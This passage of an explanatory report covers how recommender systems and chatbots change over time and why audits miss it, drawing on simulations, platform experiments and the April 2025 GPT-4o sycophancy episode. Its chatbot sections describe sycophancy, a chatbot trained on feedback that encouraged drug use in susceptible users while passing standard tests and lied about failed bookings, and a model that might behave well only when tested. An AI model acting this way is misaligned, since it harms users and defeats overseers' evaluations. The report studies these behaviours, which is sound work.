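| Unevenness of each customer's purchases (Gini) | −11% | −35% |
| Diversity across all customers | −28% | About the same |
| Similarity between customers | +110% | −33% |

At full adoption, LightGCN recommended only the 20 most popular categories, and sales of everything else stopped. Each customer's purchases became more evenly spread, while customers as a group bought a narrower range of things. Both changes can happen at once. For example, if three people each watch only videos about their own hobby, and a recommender replaces half of those videos with the same current hits, each person sees more kinds of video, but the hits make up half of all viewing.

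*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, used eight recommenders and data on 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of Last.fm, a music service. Each setting was run five times. On the Amazon data, one recommender, SpectralCF, raised the collective Gini coefficient from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. Three recommenders more than doubled the similarity between customers. On Last.fm, where listeners had 9,254 artists to choose from, similarity rose by at most about 15%. An auditor therefore can't assume that an algorithm that narrows choices in a shop will also narrow them in a music service.

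The follow-up also tracked diversity from month to month. At the end of the simulation, people who relied more on recommendations generally spread their purchases or listening more evenly than those who relied on them less. But at every adoption rate, each person's consumption became less even over time. An auditor who measured diversity only at the end could find that heavy users had the most varied habits and miss that those habits had been narrowing for two years.

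In Barlacchi and colleagues' simulation, this narrowing also occurred at an adoption rate of zero, when nobody followed the recommender. At least some of it must therefore come from the way the simulated people chose for themselves, which gives reason to doubt the researchers' view that the feedback loop caused it.

The Gini coefficient is also an odd measure of individual diversity, because the researchers calculated it only over items the person had already bought. Someone who buys only coffee gets a perfect score of 0, the same as someone who buys one each of 50 products. With SpectralCF on Last.fm, listeners' choices appeared to become more diverse mainly because they spread their listening differently over artists they already knew.

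#### Do the simulations assume their results?

The common objection that such simulations build in their own results has some force here. When the simulated customers chose for themselves, 40% of their options came from the most popular items and another 40% from their own past purchases, so some concentration and repetition was likely from the start. At full adoption, the customers never rejected the list, so the recommender was in effect training on its own suggestions. The researchers acknowledge that they left out prices, brand loyalty and the desire for novelty.

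The objection doesn't explain the differences between recommenders. Every algorithm in a given study faced customers who followed the same rules, yet LightGCN more than doubled their similarity and NeuMF reduced it by a third. The comparison between algorithms is therefore more believable than the size of any single effect. But the effects depend on details of the design. In the 2025 study, full adoption made individual purchases on Amazon clearly more even with every recommender. In the follow-up, which used a different sample from the same source of Amazon data, the effect was mild, and it was inconsistent for some recommenders.

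### Fairness fixes that wear off

If a recommender favours popular items or neglects a group of users, engineers can try to correct it, for example by giving neglected items more weight. Most test the correction only once. Stoecker and colleagues cite an earlier survey of work on popularity bias, in which 115 of 127 studies tested their methods on stored data without updating the model. A fix that passes such a test may still fail after the next retraining, because people will respond to the corrected recommendations and their responses will become training data.

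Stoecker and colleagues looked for studies that had tested a fix over several rounds of retraining or on live users. They screened 347 papers and found 24, of which 14 used only simulations, seven used only live tests and three used both. Thirteen of the 24 measured only performance, such as clicks, and four measured only fairness. Seven measured both, so platforms have few studies to show whether a fix would stay fair without driving viewers away. The review may have missed some studies because it searched a limited set of databases. It cites simulations in which a fix worked at first and later stopped working, but it doesn't show how many of the fixes tested only once would fail.

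De Pasquale and colleagues explain such failures with control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with keeping a changing system near a target, as a thermostat does. In one of their examples, a platform has 1,000 users, 495 from group 1 and 505 from group 2. In each round, it finds something to recommend to 40% of group 1 and 50% of group 2, and everyone else leaves. New users replace them in proportion to the groups' current shares. If p is group 1's share, its average share in the next round is

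0.9p + 0.1p²

After ten rounds, group 1's share has fallen from 49.5% to about 26%. Suppose the platform then runs a recruitment campaign that restores an even split, and an auditor confirms the result. If the recommendation rates that caused the decline stay the same, group 1's share will fall back to about 27% after another ten rounds. Real platforms don't lose half their users in every round, so the decline would be much slower, but a yearly audit could still miss it.

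Another example shows that a recommender can do harm even if it gives every user the best available item. Two groups of 100 people prefer a mainstream creator, and a group of 10 prefers a niche one. On the first day, everyone gets their favourite, so an audit of recommendation quality would find nothing to improve. But the niche creator reaches only 10 of the 210 people, just under 5%, and creators in this example are likely to leave if they reach less than about 10%. Once the niche creator leaves, the small group gets the mainstream one instead, and the value of its recommendations drops from 0.9 to 0.2.

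De Pasquale and colleagues suggest correcting the ranking continually. The platform sets a target for how much exposure each group of items should get over a period, and tracks how much each group has received. Items from a group that has fallen behind get a boost in proportion to the shortfall, and the boost disappears when the group catches up. This seems to suit a system that changes every week better than a single adjustment would, but someone still has to choose the target. In the example with the creators, guaranteeing everyone a minimum audience would also promote a third creator whose videos hardly anyone wants. The authors describe their simulations as intentionally simple, so the examples show how a fix can fail but don't measure how often that happens.

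### Experiments on real platforms

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on about 8.56 million Netflix subscribers over 60 days from February to April 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix released during the experiment. The improvements increased total viewing and shifted it from the most popular titles towards moderately popular ones, the opposite of what many simulations would suggest. Niche titles hardly benefited.

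The researchers' explanation is that biased logs give a recommender little data on less popular titles, so when it can't predict well what someone would like, it recommends a hit. A better algorithm needs less data to find the right viewers for a moderately popular title, but niche titles still have too little data, or too small an audience, for this to make much difference.

All the authors worked for Netflix, which has an interest in the finding that its recommender spreads attention more widely, but the random assignment and the size of the experiment make the result hard to dismiss. The experiment answers a narrower question than the simulations do, because both groups had a recommender. It compared a newer system with an older one and can't show how concentrated viewing would be without either. Sixty days may also be too short to detect slow changes in taste. Still, the result weakens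 any general claim that updates push viewers towards hits, and it fits the simulations' finding that the choice of algorithm matters a great deal.

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, come closer to observing a full cycle of the feedback loop. To reduce late-night use, a short-video platform gave a higher ranking between 1 and 5 a.m. to videos in which celebrities encouraged viewers to rest. Among randomly selected users who got these reminders, late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign week and overall use by 2.18%. Use remained higher for several weeks after the platform stopped boosting the videos.

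According to Luo and colleagues, the recommender had been showing some users fewer celebrity videos than they would have liked. Because those users rarely saw such videos, the logs contained little evidence of their interest, and ordinary retraining didn't correct the mistake. The campaign supplied the missing evidence, and the recommender then showed them more related content. On this account, the campaign revealed existing preferences rather than creating new ones.

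Random assignment shows that the campaign caused the increase, but why the increase lasted is less certain. Luo and colleagues found that the mix of recommended content had changed after the campaign, and that the effect differed with how much of this content users had seen before. Both findings support their explanation, but people's feeds would probably also have changed if the campaign had given them a new habit of watching celebrities at night. In either case, an auditor who reviewed only the reminder videos would have seen sensible advice about sleep and missed the increase.

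#### Effects on political opinions

Experiments on political opinions test more directly whether recommenders change what people think. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Nearly 5,000 people took part, according to Bocconi University, where Gauthier works.

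*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* reports that users who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to regard the investigations into Donald Trump as unacceptable. The algorithm showed more posts from conservatives and activists and fewer from traditional news outlets, according to a summary by Nature Asia. Switching had no detectable effect on which party users identified with.

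Switching the other way, from the algorithmic to the chronological feed, had little effect on opinions. The University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, explains that while the algorithm was on, people had started following new accounts, many of them run by conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was off. This may also help explain an earlier result from Facebook, which Bocconi University contrasts with the one from X. Around the 2020 election, researchers working with Meta switched off the algorithm for some users and detected no change in their political attitudes. Those users had already spent time with the algorithm, so the experiment could not measure its earlier effects on them.

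Other experiments found little effect even when researchers deliberately made recommendations one-sided. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a custom-built video site that used YouTube content. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. The results are good evidence against the idea that a single session can radicalise a typical viewer. They are much weaker evidence about the effects of daily use, and the sessions were too short for anyone to build up a list of followed accounts, as users do on X.

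Together, the experiments make the simple model in which everyone's opinions drift to an extreme look implausible. The effects found on X were modest and concerned current issues more than political identity. It matters more to an auditor that these effects continued after their cause had ended. Automated test accounts, which researchers have used to audit TikTok, can record what a feed shows but not whether it has changed anyone's opinions.

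The lasting effect of X's algorithm also conflicts with the assumption that the same model always produces the same data. People using the same chronological feed saw different posts depending on which accounts they had followed while the algorithm was on. If the video platform restored in November the exact recommender that passed the audit in January, the rate of harmful videos might not return to January's 0.6 in 100, because viewers would have spent ten months with the versions in between.

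## How user feedback changes generative models

Chatbot users rate answers, describe their lives, argue with the model and publish what it writes. Any of this can change the answers that they or other people get later.

Suppose the video platform adds a chatbot, and a 15-year-old tells it she wants to lose weight fast. She gives a thumbs-up to an encouraging answer, and the developer uses her rating to train the next version. The chatbot stores her goal in its memory and brings it up a week later. She posts its diet tips under a video, and another developer collects them as training text. If the chatbot also learned during use, her thumbs-up could change the model itself the same day.

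An auditor who tests today's model from a new account would miss something different in each case.

| Route | What changes | Who gets different answers | What the auditor misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings and conversations used in later training | The next version of the model | Everyone | What the next version learns from users |
| Memory and context | The text the model receives | Usually one user | Answers to people with a history |
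| Machine-written training data | The next version of the model | Everyone | Errors that persist or grow over several rounds of training |
| Learning during deployment | The model in service | Possibly everyone | Anything learned after the test |

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them when it should not have. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

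OpenAI trains model updates in two steps. It first fine-tunes a model on good answers written by people or existing models. It then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scoring criteria include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

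OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from a few days earlier, blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. It also described thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a normal part of training, so the extra signal was probably what was new in April, not the use of ratings itself. Neither account reports a test with that signal removed, so the ratings are a likely contributor to the problem but not a proven cause.

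#### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they had no specific instruction to look for sycophancy. The release process had no test for it either, although OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged flattery.

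OpenAI trusted the positive numbers over the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was a weak check because, like the new reward signal, it largely measured whether users liked the answers. A model that has learned to win approval should do well on such a test even if its advice is bad.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. This change is an example of version drift. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

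An auditor testing ChatGPT on one random day of 2025 would have had just over a 1% chance of encountering the faulty version. A rule requiring a new audit after every major update might also have missed it, because OpenAI expected the change to be fairly subtle and did not announce it prominently, though the company has since concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch".

### Do people reward flattery?

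The GPT-4o case suggests a simple explanation for sycophancy: people like agreement, so a model trained on their ratings learns to agree. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested part of this explanation at Meta in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They took three datasets of people's choices between answers and had a language model grade how strongly each answer agreed with the user.

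In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Much of this preference for agreeable answers was harmless, because it often appeared where the user was right.

The datasets differed sharply when the user was wrong. For invalid claims about morals or personal relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena collects votes from ordinary users, so it is the closest of the three to ChatGPT's thumbs-up button. Community Alignment asks annotators in five countries to compare answers for research on values. Who rates the answers, and in what setting, therefore seems to matter more than any general human taste for flattery.

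Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these choices, so their figures do not measure how much sycophancy a model would learn. Reinforcement learning can exploit even a weak preference, if consistent, and can find preferences that only a few users have.

### Training on simulated users

Five months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that training on user feedback can lead a chatbot to manipulate and deceive users. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. The researchers then trained the chatbot on conversations with especially good or bad ratings, let it talk to more simulated users and repeated the process. As in performative prediction, each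 version of the model influenced the data used to train the next.

In one setting, users asked a chatbot to support harmful wishes, such as taking drugs, and rated supportive answers highly. The chatbot learned to encourage these wishes within a few rounds. In another setting, the chatbot had to book a trip with a tool that always failed, and users could not see the failure. It learned to claim that the booking had worked or to talk users out of travelling.

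Most real users would not reward a chatbot for encouraging drug use. Williams and colleagues therefore made only some users in the drug-use setting susceptible, and described them in the conversation as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage drug use in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The same targeting appeared when the two groups differed in other ways, so it did not depend on the word "gullible".

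Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change after training. When 2% of users were susceptible, the scores were no different from the original model's, because harmful answers to so few users barely change an average. An auditor who samples 100 users at random will meet only two susceptible users on average, and has a 13% chance of meeting none.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, and neither reliably removed the harmful behaviour. They added conventional safety data, up to 75% of the training material. The harmful behaviour hardly decreased, but the model scored better on the standard tests, so an auditor would have been more likely to pass it. They also used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead discouraged people from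 making them.

These experiments had no real users, and the researchers chose ratings that would reward harm. The largest model they tried had 27 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading chatbots are thought to have. The experiments showed that training on ratings can produce hidden, targeted behaviour, but not how often this happens. Williams and colleagues recommend checking the model on conversations like those in its training data. Normally only the developer has such conversations, so an outside auditor would have to work inside the laboratory.

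### What later tests of ChatGPT found

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also scored answers for sycophancy while training GPT-5, released that August, and rewarded the model for avoiding it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the average sycophancy score on a fixed set of messages fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model. In early tests on live traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

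The figures from live use are better evidence than the fixed test, because a model trained against a sycophancy score should do well on similar messages. But OpenAI reported these figures itself, and gave only relative reductions without the underlying rates.

Independent tests support the improvement. Kirgis and colleagues simulated users who expressed delusions or conspiracy beliefs, and found three times as much harmful behaviour from GPT-4o as from GPT-5 in the ordinary ChatGPT interface. However, GPT-5 still flattered users and rarely contradicted them.

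They also ran the same 14 conversation openings through OpenAI's API, the interface that software uses to reach a model. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the chat window, while GPT-5 behaved somewhat better through the API. Most researchers test through the API because it is easier to automate, so an auditor who does the same could overestimate how much harm GPT-4o causes in the chat window and underestimate how much GPT-5 causes there.

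Behaviour also changed during a conversation. GPT-4o suggested seeking outside help most often around the fourth of 20 turns and less often after that, whereas GPT-5 suggested it more and more often until near the end. The two models had similar totals. Neither a test with a single question nor an average over the whole conversation would have shown the difference.

A model update probably explains the reversal in GPT-5's behaviour between August and October 2025, which Kirgis and colleagues also found. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), the company updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October after working with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI reports a 65 to 80% reduction in responses that fell short of its standards in sensitive conversations.

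### Memory changes the answers without changing the model

A language model's answer depends on its context, the text it receives with each request. The context can include earlier conversations or a profile that a memory system has built from them. Two people who ask the same question may therefore get different answers, even though the model's weights stay the same.

In 2025, OpenAI wrote that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. Researchers have since found large effects in some models. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) gave 38 US college students a chatbot for two weeks, and the students sent an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, with and without the students' chat histories. The conflicts came from a Reddit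 forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all ten, so an answer counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest any wrongdoing by the poster.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with earlier conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
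| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For the first three models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it summarised. One reason may be that the prompt with the profile also included an instruction to personalise the answer, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge. An auditor would therefore need to test the profile together with the instructions a real product uses.

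In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) examined whether the way memory systems summarise is another cause. They generated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief, stored them in three commercial memory systems and then asked a related question. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly without any history switched to the user's wrong answer.

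On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched its answer 5.7% of the time when it received the whole earlier conversation. With memory systems, it switched more often: 18.1% of the time with Zep, 34.3% with MemOS and 41.2% with Mem0. On questions about science and medicine, the rate rose only from 1.1% with the whole conversation to between 2.6% and 3.7% with the memory systems.

The memory systems tended to keep what the user had said and drop the assistant's correction. When the assistant in the stored conversation criticised the user's belief instead of supporting it, the rate of switching on moral questions fell from 24.8% to 15.7% with Zep, but only from 43.7% to 42.1% with Mem0. If the user then admitted the mistake, the Mem0 rate dropped to 6.9%. But when the user had been right and the model wrong, stored memories led the model to the correct answer in 72 to 87% of the moral cases.

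The conversations were artificial, and each contained a mistake about the question that followed. Ordinary memories are less closely tied to the question being asked. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of an invented user, followed by a message from that user that invited undue agreement. The profile raised the rate of undue agreement in all 14 models, by an average of 7 points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference.

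The profile also had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the question. Undue agreement was then only 2.4 to 3.5 points higher on average than in a model with no profile or history. Conversation length alone does not explain the increase, since a long conversation about maths, science and coding, without a profile, slightly reduced undue agreement.

Personalisation does not always make a model more submissive. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) tested nine models with randomly assembled user profiles. It found that personalisation increased the models' emotional alignment with users, but its effect on their independence of judgement depended on their role.

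Some failures can occur only in a system with memory. *OP-Bench* (2026) includes a test of whether an assistant will confirm a memory it never stored, for instance when a user wrongly insists that they discussed a medicine last month. An auditor who opens a new account for every question can't run such a test. Kirgis and colleagues used ChatGPT's temporary chats to keep one conversation from affecting the next. This made sense for comparing models, but it meant the results didn't cover the effects of memory.

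### When a model's output becomes training data

Machine-written material reaches new models in several ways. OpenAI fine-tunes its models partly on answers from existing models. Users publish chatbot text, which developers may collect for training. Developers can also have a language model, instead of people, rate answers during reinforcement learning.

An AI judge can introduce sycophancy even if nobody asks for it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

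They then trained a small Llama model with each set of instructions, and with a second set that favoured the opposite value. After 1,000 training steps, the models showed undue agreement in 39.9% of cases when the judge favoured the value, 36.9% when it favoured the opposite, and 37.9% when it was neutral. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and 20 random values produced changes in both directions. The gap between the two opposing judges grew steadily from 0.3 points after ten steps to 3 points at the end, so a test early in training would have found almost nothing.

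*EchoTrace* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) followed machine-made data through repeated retraining. It studied recommenders that use language models to invent extra purchases or views for little-known items, to write user profiles and to choose the recommendations. The data came from MovieLens (films), Amazon (books) and Yelp (local businesses). The researchers divided the later part of each dataset into five periods. In each period, simulated users accepted the same number of recommendations as the number of items real users had chosen, and the researchers retrained the system on the resulting data.

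In the written profiles for MovieLens, the language model gave 93% of users the wrong occupation and 74% the wrong age. It described many of them as film critics, an occupation that does not appear in the dataset. The error rate for occupations was still above 93% in the fifth period, so retraining had not corrected the problem.

The recommender that used a language model to choose items also began to divide its users. Park and colleagues sorted users into two groups by their position in the system's internal representation, and on MovieLens the distance between the groups grew from 3.73 to 9.29 over the five periods. The groups watched nearly the same genres, so the division did not reflect an obvious difference in taste. LightGCN, a conventional recommender, showed a much weaker division or none.

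This result is suggestive but hard to interpret. Park and colleagues defined the groups by their final positions and then traced them backwards, which would tend to make the earlier distances look smaller. Users also don't experience distances inside the model.

When all new training data came from the recommender, its recall (the share of users' real choices that it recommended) fell by up to 6.2% between the first and last periods. When half came from users' real choices, recall rose by 23.7%. Biased and invented information remained, though generally at lower levels. A test in the first period would have found the false occupations, but could not have shown whether recall would fall or rise, because that depended on how much real behaviour went into the later training data.

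### If a model learned while people used it

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that current evaluations assume a model doesn't change after it is tested. A developer trains a model, freezes its weights, has it tested and releases it. The test results apply to users because they get the same model that the evaluators examined. If the weights kept changing in response to users, then soon after release people would be using a different model from the one tested.

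The article describes a hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot, that learns whenever a programmer accepts, rejects or corrects its suggestions. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it, so it becomes better at exploiting such flaws. Other users object when it refuses a request. Many have a legitimate reason for asking, so it learns to refuse less often, even when someone has a bad reason. These changes happen without anyone attacking the system or deciding to change its safety rules.

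New learning could also overwrite the model's safety training, because both are stored in the same weights. More frequent testing would not entirely solve the problem. If the model also learned from the tests, it might learn to recognise them and behave well only when tested.

#### How far current products learn this way

The conclusion follows if a product works like CodeBot but, according to the article, such learning had not reached frontier models at scale in January 2026 and might be a long way off. A month earlier, Wilf-Townsend (2025) wrote in Lawfare that released models do not typically learn from their users. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, May 2026) describes memory as already widely used and weight changes after release as a subject of research.

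None of these works surveys the products of late 2026, but in October 2026 suppliers still sold access to fixed versions of their models. CodeBot is therefore probably still a poor description of the main commercial language models.

Other parts of a product may learn from feedback sooner than the generative model does. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, ChatGPT used a router to decide whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model should answer. OpenAI described the router as "continuously trained on real signals", including which answers people preferred and when they switched models. It did not say how often it deployed a newly trained router. An auditor could test both models, find them unchanged and miss that the router had begun to send more medical questions to the faster one.

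The Oxford article also excludes memory from its argument, since memory doesn't change the weights and a developer can delete a harmful entry. This distinction matters for repairs, because nobody knows how to reliably remove one bad lesson from a model's weights, but it matters much less to an auditor who measures behaviour. GPT-5.2 switched to a user's wrong moral answer seven times as often with Mem0 as without it, even though its weights were the same.

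Pacchiardi and colleagues count memory as a form of continual learning and want evaluators to follow a system's behaviour over time. Their definition is more useful for behavioural audits. Memory may also extend beyond one user. The forum post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that copies of a model could pass goals and values to one another through a shared memory bank, though this is a prediction, not an observed case.

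#### Whether frozen versions are enough

Freezing a model between updates removes some of the difficulty of auditing it, because an auditor can test a stable version, repeat the test and compare that version with the next one. OpenAI was able to withdraw the April 2025 update because it still had the previous version and knew which release had caused the problem.

Freezing a model version gives evaluators time to look for problems, but they can still miss them. OpenAI tested the faulty GPT-4o as a separate version before releasing it, but its release process had no test for the fault. Freezing the model also doesn't freeze its memory of a user, which can change the answers that user gets from one day to the next.

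The benefit also shrinks as updates become more frequent. A developer who retrained a chatbot on user ratings every hour would produce 8,760 frozen versions a year. If sycophancy grew a little with every version, the developer could still restore an older version but would first have to work out which one.

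## Telling a change in the system from a change in its users and content

Suppose the auditor returns to the video platform in November and finds that 1.4% of the videos recommended to under-18s break the platform's rules, up from 0.6% in January. The recommender may have become worse, creators may have uploaded more harmful videos, the viewers may have changed, the people who judge the videos may have become stricter, or one of the samples may have been unrepresentative by chance. The platform can go back to an older model, but that won't help much if the problem is what people upload.

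| Possible cause | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Algorithm | Old and new versions at the same time, on randomly assigned users |
| Content | One version and the same accounts, with January's videos and with November's |
| Users | One version and the same videos, with January's viewers and with November's |
| Measuring instrument | Old and new methods on the same recommendations |
| Chance | Two identical measurements at the same time |

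An auditor can rarely make all five comparisons, but even two can narrow down the causes of a rise. Suppose the platform has a holdout group, users it keeps on January's version to measure the effect of later changes. In November, the auditor finds 1.1 harmful videos in 100 in this group, so updates account for 0.3 points of the rise. The reviewers then judge January's sample again and find 0.8 in 100 instead of 0.6. If they have become equally strict about November's videos, that explains another 0.2 points. The remaining 0.3 must come from new content, different users or chance.

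Chance could also explain the 0.3 points attributed to the updates. With 5,700 recommendations from each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.4 points. The auditor would need about 21,500 recommendations from each group for an 80% chance of detecting a true 0.3-point difference, and more if many of the recommendations came from the same viewers.

Because of the feedback loop, a change in viewers' behaviour may be partly caused by the algorithm. A holdout group that began in January captures this effect because its members used the old version all year. But it misses effects that reach both groups. For example, creators make videos for the version most people use, and those videos also appear in the holdout group's feeds.

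### Repeating TikTok audits after three years

In a sockpuppet audit, automated accounts imitate users and record what a platform shows them. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues tried to repeat two such audits of TikTok's main feed, For You, one by Boeker and Urman (2022) and the other by Vombatkere and colleagues (2024). Both earlier audits examined which user actions most influence TikTok's recommendations. The new team ran its accounts in January and February 2025, more than three and a half years after Boeker and Urman ran theirs. The work took about nine person-months.

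The team tested 17 scenarios, each with two new accounts running at the same time. In most scenarios, the control account only watched videos, while the personalised account differed in one way, such as liking certain videos, following creators, watching for longer or connecting from another country. Each account saw 250 videos in each of four sessions, about a day apart. Because both accounts used TikTok on the same days, a news event or a wave of new uploads was unlikely to explain a difference between them.

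In one scenario, both accounts behaved identically, which showed how much feeds differ by chance. The researchers compared the feeds by the share of hashtags that two videos had in common. The average similarity was only 10%, compared with 35% in Boeker and Urman's audit, and Mosnar and colleagues conclude that TikTok's recommendations have become much more varied. But elsewhere they report 25 to 38% for US control accounts that also behaved identically, which would mean little had changed. They don't reconcile these figures.

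#### What seemed to have changed

In the earlier audits, following a creator influenced the feed most, while watching a video and liking one had about the same influence. In 2025, watching had the most influence and following came second. Likes mattered only when the account liked videos on consistent topics. The earlier audits had also found that watching more than 75% of a video made little further difference, but in 2025, accounts that watched videos of interest four times received clearly more videos on those topics.

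One result held up. About 36% of recommendations matched the accounts' interests, within the 30 to 50% that Vombatkere and colleagues had found.

The new order of influence may not reflect a change in the recommender. After the audit, the researchers requested the accounts' data from TikTok under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The watch histories were almost complete, but most accounts' likes and follows were missing. They were also missing for ordinary people who used only the website, while actions in the mobile app appeared as expected. Following may therefore have had less influence than watching because the website didn't pass follows on to the recommender. The earlier audits also used the website, so if follows registered then, something at TikTok did change, though not necessarily the algorithm.

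#### What broke

TikTok changed the structure of its web pages several times during the study, so the researchers had to keep adapting their software. Boeker and Urman's published code lacked essential parts, and the link to the other team's code no longer worked. Advertisements now made up about a quarter of the feed and livestreams a twentieth. TikTok banned five of the accounts towards the end of the audit and another 15 afterwards. It banned accounts in Italy so quickly that the team dropped that country from the audit. Some of the servers rented to make accounts appear to be in a particular country turned out to be elsewhere.

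The team also changed the method deliberately. It replaced outdated interests, such as a sports event from the year of the original audit. It also corrected a flaw in the earlier work, where some accounts had watched videos of interest for a smaller share of their length than other videos. Both changes were sensible, but either could also help explain why the old and new results differ.

#### Two metrics, two answers

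The team first measured personalisation by the popularity of the videos shown, because a feed that adapts to one person should contain more niche videos with fewer views. When accounts liked or followed at random, the average popularity of their videos fell by 67% between the first and last 125 videos, compared with 18% for the control accounts. When accounts watched random videos for longer, it fell by only 2%, compared with 38% for the controls. By this measure, liking and following strongly increased personalisation, while watching for longer seemed to reduce it.

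The hashtag results suggested nearly the opposite. The personalised feed moved away from the control feed only in the watching scenarios, and only by 1 to 2%. Random likes made the two feeds about 9% more similar. The results also depended on how strictly the team compared hashtags. Under the strict measure, feeds from other countries had far less in common with the US control feeds than the US control feeds had with one another. When a single matching hashtag was enough, feeds from other countries had about 65% in common with the US control feeds, which had 80 to 90% in common with one another.

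Most scenarios used only one pair of accounts, though the team repeated a few and found no significant differences between the repeats. The study is good evidence that an audit's findings depend on its method, but weaker evidence that TikTok's algorithm changed. If the earlier teams had published every video their accounts received, Mosnar and colleagues could have applied the new metrics to the old feeds and determined whether the choice of metric explained the different findings.

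### What each instrument can separate

| Instrument | What it holds steady | What it can't separate | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sockpuppets | User behaviour | A new algorithm from new content | Constant repairs and banned accounts |
| Donated user data | Nothing, but it records real behaviour | The algorithm from users' own choices | Recruitment and privacy protection |
| Panel followed over time | The people or accounts in the sample | The algorithm from news, seasons and ageing | Months of collection, and members who drop out |
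| Internal platform data | Depends on what the platform records | Causes that changed together | A formal application and secure storage |
| Holdout group | Nearly everything except the version | Effects that reach both groups | The platform's cooperation, and users left on an old version |

Sockpuppets give an auditor the most control over the users, but they behave less naturally than people do. Two recent audits tried to improve them. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) used TikTok's mobile app, whereas most earlier audits used the website. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) had language models control 68 accounts to make their behaviour more realistic. But the language models then become part of the measuring instrument, so if a supplier replaces one between two audits, the simulated users change as well.

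Real users can request their own data from a platform and give it to researchers. These donations show what people watched, including on days when no audit was running. But they can't show what would have happened if the same person had behaved differently, and people who volunteer their viewing history may not be typical.

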